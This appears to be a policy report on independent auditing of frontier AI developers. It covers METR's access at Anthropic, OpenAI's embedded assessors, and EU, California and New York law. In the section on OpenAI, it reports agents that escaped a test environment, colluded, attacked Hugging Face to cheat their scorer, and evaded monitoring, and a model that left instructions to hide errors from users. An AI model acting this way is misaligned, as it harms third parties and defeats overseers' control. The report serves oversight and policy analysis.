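Precautions against leaks can also weaken an audit. Employees may be less frank in front of a company observer, and METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff. The harder problem is that a trade secret may itself be evidence of risk. For example, a training method that makes a model improve much faster is valuable to competitors, but an evaluator needs to know about it to judge how soon the model could become dangerous.

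### The terms Anthropic announced in October

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report on CNA. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, within those limits, Anthropic's staff could share information with the six as they would with a colleague who worked on the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals.

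Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. An evaluator might need them, for example, to judge whether a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning where no monitor can read it. The six evaluators are also separated from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

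Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what it removed. METR said its report would describe the scope of its work, its access and any other limitations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

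Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | Whether it can publish freely |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | No, Anthropic must approve the report |
| Middle | More internal information | Yes, subject to redactions that it can dispute publicly |
| Highest | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams can see | Yes, subject to redactions that it can dispute publicly |

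SecureBio, which also tested OpenAI's Astra, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. This gives SecureBio a reason to avoid offending Anthropic with its findings.

Anthropic does not need the power to stop a whole report. A trial period is useful because an inexperienced evaluator might misread a test or mishandle a secret, but Anthropic could guard against those mistakes by checking a draft for factual errors and confidential details.

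### How fast Anthropic's research was accelerating

On 5 November 2026, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The work had started before the new terms, though the timing made the report look like their first result. According to METR's text, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, its team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's essay and two months before the announcement. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year and that the process was separate from the embedded evaluators.

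METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a large enough speedup could make dangerous capabilities appear suddenly. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the evidence. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of its training methods, counts of the code its staff produced, and data on its spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR's full report was about 100 pages long.

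The central measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in a document about its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models, so outsiders could not have produced it without special access.

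Taking the other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

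The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR had made a similar criticism of Anthropic's survey in May.

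The estimate of a doubling could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other kinds of work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration was a return to normal. But the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and METR may not have given this enough weight. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that members of METR's team disagreed. They saw no sign of a bottleneck that would hold back progress over the next 12 months, but their view had changed several times as they learned more.

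In a separate review published the same day, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and examined other unpublished data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press article published by KSL.

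The criticism that Anthropic's own risk report had understated the speedup is stronger evidence of METR's independence than the finding that the rate of progress had doubled. The doubling was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast. The criticism is much harder to turn into good publicity.

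### Evidence the public cannot see

For the study of acceleration, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The October terms limit redactions to narrow categories, so the November report does not show how those terms will work in practice. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR added a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss.

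Readers can see the estimate of 1.9, but much of the evidence that persuaded METR is redacted. Experts who saw that evidence might not all reach METR's conclusion, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the factory's smoke again, but no outsider can repeat METR's work without Anthropic's permission.

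McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. This is a serious argument, since competitors would want to copy whatever had doubled Anthropic's pace. However, Anthropic also profits from keeping the information secret, and an outsider cannot tell how many of the redactions the safety argument required. In 2025 METR had told readers that Anthropic's redactions were justified, but in its summary of the November report it gives Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it.

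More people could check the evidence without it being made public. The post on thezvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator could also, less confrontationally, read the full report under the same confidentiality rules and state publicly whether it reached the same conclusion. Competitors would learn almost nothing new, and the public would no longer depend on METR alone.

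### Who pays METR and Accenture

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, so unlike Arthur Andersen with Enron, it would not lose a fee if it fell out with Anthropic. It is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

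METR still depends on AI companies for access to their models and for tokens, the units in which the companies measure and charge for use. It relies on both for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and only Anthropic can give it early access to an unreleased Anthropic model. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

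Anthropic has a very different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which it named in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will try to break the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models and assess whether the models behave as intended. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly. Anthropic said the money should come from a common pool or a government, but that neither source yet existed.

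Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That alone rules it out as a third party, regardless of its fees. It also fails to meet Anthropic's own requirement, listed by Clubic, that an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

A customer has some reason to look for faults in a product its own staff use. Accenture is also large enough to afford losing Anthropic's business, since even $200 million a year would be a small fraction of its revenue, which is in the tens of billions of dollars. But the managers of its Anthropic contract could have much more to lose than the firm does, like the Andersen partners who handled Enron's account.

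### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A large bank, like an AI developer, understands its own risks better than any outsider. An examiner who is there all year, like an internal auditor, can hear about things that never appear in a formal report.

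In the United States, federal law lets bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, whether or not the bank agrees. Regulators can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers. METR's rights come from an agreement with Anthropic, which also chooses who evaluates it. If Anthropic refuses to hand over a document, METR can tell the public that its access was limited, but it can't demand the document. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August risk report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, although METR reviewed two sections anyway.

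METR's team is also small, with six people, while INPO sends about 20 to evaluate one nuclear plant. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier AI developer, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unexamined. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was delighted by the announcement, because companies rarely give outsiders this much access voluntarily. Strand has a point about access, but METR's own record supports Krell's estimate of the workload, since METR spent 11 weeks on the single question of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

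METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic, whereas bank examiners' reports and ratings are normally confidential. A bank regulator can still act on findings that the public never sees, but METR cannot order Anthropic to change anything. Its influence depends on persuading other people, so each redaction weakens it more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

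## OpenAI's embedded assessors and the dismissed safety researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

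OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Even if OpenAI had been completely honest, it would have given an auditor a false picture that week, because it had not yet noticed its models' role.

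### The inquiry on OpenAI's premises

At the end of July, OpenAI let in three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. METR took no fee, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The team did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered, which excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

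The investigators could describe one attack in detail but could not say how unusual it was. In September, a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a Time report in which an OpenAI employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while". The letter asked OpenAI to list those incidents and to say whether it had kept any information from the investigators.

The team's access improved over time. It had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice, for six days in all. It first received about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they probably overrepresented the agents most involved in it. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The team then checked whether its data included the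 agents that had sent 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This tested whether the data were complete as well as correct, but OpenAI had also supplied the record of the messages.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search them, even though copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the results were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The team noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught any.

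According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own 37-page account. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not vouch for it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, with helping to validate its key findings.

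Under the terms of the inquiry, OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. The team stated that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The team also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions.

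### Altman's pledge and the three dismissals

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes his phrase, "employee-like access". OpenAI's fuller statement later that month was more cautious. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*, the company promised proportionate access for assessments with a clearly defined and agreed scope, within legal, security and intellectual-property limits. An assessor working to an agreed scope may have to ask before following up an unexpected problem, which an employee can usually do without asking.

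On 8 October, three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, announced that OpenAI had dismissed them the week before. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

OpenAI replied that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It denied punishing them for speaking out about safety. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further, but did not say how.

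Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a letter in which the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to outside evaluators, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

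The public evidence does not settle who is right, and both sides may be partly right. A researcher could sincerely think a detail was harmless and necessary for METR's work while the company considered it secret. Whoever is right, OpenAI has not explained publicly which disclosures crossed the line, so a cautious employee may tell an assessor less than the rules allow.

Inspectors need staff who will talk to them, because records seldom show what has been left out. At Peach Bottom, the regulator learned about the sleeping operators from engineers who worked alongside them. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had compiled the data it gave them. Even an auditor who can demand any record needs an insider to suggest which one to ask for. Whistleblower law may protect someone who reports a serious breach, but inspections also depend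 on tentative remarks that nobody would take to a regulator.

### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered them some of the resources its own researchers use and said the work would support its commitments under the White House accord. All four can publish findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, but their tasks and terms differ.

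Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for subversion, meaning covert attempts by models to work against their developers' intentions. It will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

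These claims are specific enough to be proven wrong. OpenAI has already reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

Apollo gets relevant code, training data and records of models' reasoning and rewards, and can question versions of a model saved partway through training. This access covers only agreed models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI must approve them. Apollo plans two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims.

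Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will give it access to selected tests, many transcripts, the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe, and a handful of models, at least one of them used only inside the company. OpenAI will also provide researchers who can explain the material.

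Transluce controls its report, but under the agreement it cannot publish results about internal-only models. If OpenAI's tests missed deception in its most capable internal model, Transluce could not tell the public, only the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.) METR can test versions of the model saved during the run, read records of its training and evaluation, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within the run, so it has a fair chance of finding failures there that OpenAI missed. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the agreed scope is narrower. OpenAI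 also expects METR to assess its monitoring system again, once they agree on the scope. METR has much wider access at Anthropic.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Its researchers will analyse models during training and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. They will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This work could make models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to an audit. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might later buy it.

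### Disputes and conflicts of interest

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Each person Transluce sends needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Governments can likewise reject individual weapons inspectors. OpenAI could reasonably use its veto to keep out someone with shares in a competitor, but not to keep out a critic.

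Transluce's published terms mention no cooling-off period, a wait before an assessor can take a job with OpenAI or one of its competitors. Such a wait would protect OpenAI's secrets from competitors, and it would also protect the audit, because an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient.

OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask for redactions. The published terms set no deadline for this review, which could matter a lot if the report warned about a model OpenAI was about to release. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee.

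The committee can delay a release until OpenAI resolves a safety concern, according to OpenAI (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticises OpenAI's restructuring, quotes trial evidence that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and met no resistance. The campaign still doubts that the non-profit oversees the company independently enough.

### What happens to an employee's warning

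Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which Apollo calls an attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told an Apollo assessor that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had failed for two weeks, Apollo could not publish that without an attestation or independent evidence.

If the engineer is not on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI then knows who wanted to talk, and after the October dismissals the engineer may decide not to. An approved engineer can tell Apollo directly. Apollo might then check the monitoring logs for a two-week gap, if the gap falls within the agreed period and OpenAI does not withhold the logs on security grounds.

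| What happens next | What Apollo can publish |
|---|---|
| OpenAI confirms the failure | The failure, without any details that OpenAI redacts as confidential |
| OpenAI declines, but other evidence proves the failure | The same |
| OpenAI declines, and Apollo cannot prove the failure | That OpenAI declined an attestation, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |

In the last case, readers would know that something was missing from the report but not that the monitoring had failed. They would learn little from the refusal, because OpenAI would decline to confirm a false statement as well as a true but embarrassing one. If employees make ten statements and six are true, a candid company confirms those six and declines to confirm the four false ones. An evasive company confirms only two of the true statements and declines the other eight, four of which are true. A reader who sees one refusal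 cannot tell which kind of company made it.

The rule lets OpenAI keep a true allegation out of the report unless Apollo finds other evidence. It has some justification, because employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a company has more to lose by lying in a written confirmation than by leaving a rumour unanswered. But Apollo could guard against error in other ways, such as by publishing the allegation alongside OpenAI's reply, as a newspaper would.

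If the failure involved an internal-only model, Transluce's terms would instead bar it from publishing its findings about the model, even with proof. Transluce could take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee, which might delay a release without the public learning why.

### Disclosing an audit's limits

Apollo sees the right to publicly explain its conditions and limits as an essential part of its agreement, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Transluce has promised to report what additional access it requests, what OpenAI grants or refuses, and how this affects its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

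METR and Redwood had weaker rights in an earlier exercise. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

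Someone who reads such a summary cannot tell how much the company removed. A list of refusals and redactions helps, and it need not expose trade secrets. An assessor can say that OpenAI withheld the training code without describing the code. The list also gives the company a reason to refuse less often. But even a fully candid list does not replace the missing evidence. If OpenAI withheld the logs needed to settle Apollo's third claim, readers would learn why Apollo could not settle it, but not whether the claim was true.

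### Whether the agreements meet the pledge

Critics say the agreements are much narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could reveal problems that staff discussed but never formally reported. They may also contain personal or legally privileged material, which would justify some filtering but hardly a complete ban.

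None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, as thezvi points out. METR had asked to study past incidents, but the announced tasks also leave out a general review of them. In a lawsuit that week, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics quoted by thezvi, considers the projects a reasonable first step.

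OpenAI had detailed proposals to work from, although the field has no settled standard. In September, Charnock and colleagues recommended continuous assessments, with reports published at least every quarter. The assessments would cover alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents. OpenAI's first phase focuses on alignment and monitoring. None of the four announced tasks is mainly about security controls, although the agents had got around such controls in July.

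The lack of a standard also does not explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI may instead have found that broad access was harder to arrange than Altman expected, and a short pilot is a sensible way to discover practical problems.

OpenAI's next agreement with Transluce should help show which explanation is right. They intend to begin an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would give Transluce access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions, but they have not settled the details. Transluce's first pilot runs into January, so its report will probably appear around the time OpenAI has to decide how much more access to give.

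## Laws that require AI developers to be checked

OpenAI voluntarily signed the agreements its four assessors work under. Two laws in force in December 2026 leave developers less choice. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes that an Illinois law also starts in 2027. Congress has not passed a comparable federal law.

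| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Outside experts wrote the Code, and each developer writes its own framework under it | The developer | The developer |
| Who chooses the outside evaluator | The developer | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, if it uses one |
| How the state gets evidence | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model | Developers must send reports, and the attorney general can issue subpoenas | Developers must send reports, and the attorney general can investigate |
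| What the public sees | Summaries, where managing the risk requires them | Frameworks and model reports, but not incident reports | Frameworks and model reports, but not incident reports |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

### External evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice

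The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act lets the developer do all the testing, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires outside evaluators. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

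Companies can choose whether to sign the Code. Those that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while the others must show this another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions. One is for a model that is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the full process. The other is for a signatory that looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

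Both exceptions are reasonable, since repeating every test for a minor update would waste scarce experts' time. But the developer makes the first judgement in each case, by comparing the new model with the old one or by deciding which applicants are qualified. It must justify these decisions to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules, so weak reasons could cause it trouble later.

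Under the Code, adequate access may include the model's written reasoning, its internal activations, and a version with few or no safeguards, depending on the test. Evaluators also need enough computing power, technical help and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, the same figure as in AEF-1. Because this is only an example, a test as short as SecureBio's test of Astra would not automatically breach the Code.

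The Code requires independent evaluators to test models, but nobody outside the company has to check whether its managers followed its framework. The company reviews that itself at least once a year and sends the result to the AI Office, which leaves most of the audit to the developer and the regulator.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules.

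This is much closer to an inspection right than anything METR or Apollo has. However, the AI Act's rules on models do not expressly give officials the power to enter a developer's offices and search them. Officials can ask for every incident report, but they could still miss an incident that nobody wrote up.

### What SB 53 requires in California

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. Before it releases a new model, it must publish a report on the model's capabilities, its limits and the results of safety assessments. Every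 three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

The report on each new model must state how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Customers and journalists can then ask about the disclosure, but the rule does not require developers to give evaluators access.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes loss of control over a model that leads to death or bodily injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The definition may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody is known to have been hurt. In September 2026 Governor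 Gavin Newsom ordered officials to study a wider definition that would cover the recent incidents (Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026)).

The law also forbids a developer from punishing employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and lets employees sue if they are punished. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not mention outside evaluators, so an employee who reports a danger to METR or Apollo may have no protection under this law.

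### How a company's own promises become enforceable

A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under SB 53. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A false or misleading statement about compliance is a separate violation, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith. Each company decides which tests a model should pass and how long to wait before using it, and the law makes those decisions binding, so legislators did not need to know the answers themselves.

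In 2024, Anthropic admitted lapses such as finishing tests late, and nobody could fine the company for them. If Anthropic's promises had been in a framework under SB 53, each lapse could have been a violation.

Anthropic replaced its sixfold safety margin with informal estimates before SB 53 existed, so it was not avoiding a fine. But a court could easily establish that a company missed a sixfold margin, and would find it much harder to establish that an informal estimate was inadequate.

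Suppose two developers each start using a new model to build its successor after three days. One had promised in its framework to wait 14 days, and the other had promised to wait for "an appropriate period". The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although they did the same thing. Lawyers at both companies therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

A developer can also keep its precise promises out of the binding document. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is separate from the document it wrote to meet the law, so breaching the Preparedness Framework does not necessarily violate the law. A developer can also amend the binding document, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The amendment does not excuse earlier violations, but it can mean that the same conduct no longer violates the law.

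The $1 million penalty is small for the largest developers. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. If it thought the state had a one in ten chance of discovering a violation, the expected fine would be $100,000, which is unlikely to delay a profitable release. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. A court judgment that a developer broke its own safety rules would also damage its reputation, which might hurt it more than the fine.

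A vaguely written framework protects a developer less under the EU's AI Act than under California's SB 53. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office can object that a framework is too weak even if the developer has followed every word of it. SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain topics, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties, but it mostly leaves the developer to describe how it approaches them.

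*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, treats the amount of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. It supports the law's basic bargain, in which companies design their own risk management and the government checks their claims, because rules written too early could entrench bad policy. The later jobs of the report's contributors also show how few people do this work. One writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the state office that receives developers' reports.

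An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act addressed vague frameworks more directly. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis from before the final amendments, lists a requirement that protocols be specific enough for someone to readily determine whether the developer had followed them. This is close to the first of the eight conditions for a credible audit. Such a rule would exclude wording like "an appropriate period" without setting how long a company must wait.

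### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The main difference is that developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

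New York has also set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. The office can make rules and may be able to require more detail than the statute does. It opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law a week after the portal opened.

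New York exempts the incident reports from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California exempts its reports too, although its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage developers to report more candidly, as INPO argued for nuclear plants. Unlike INPO's reports, these go to a government that can act on them, but outsiders will have little information about whether it does.

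### California's rules for AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes them as two tiers, a compulsory register and a voluntary credential.

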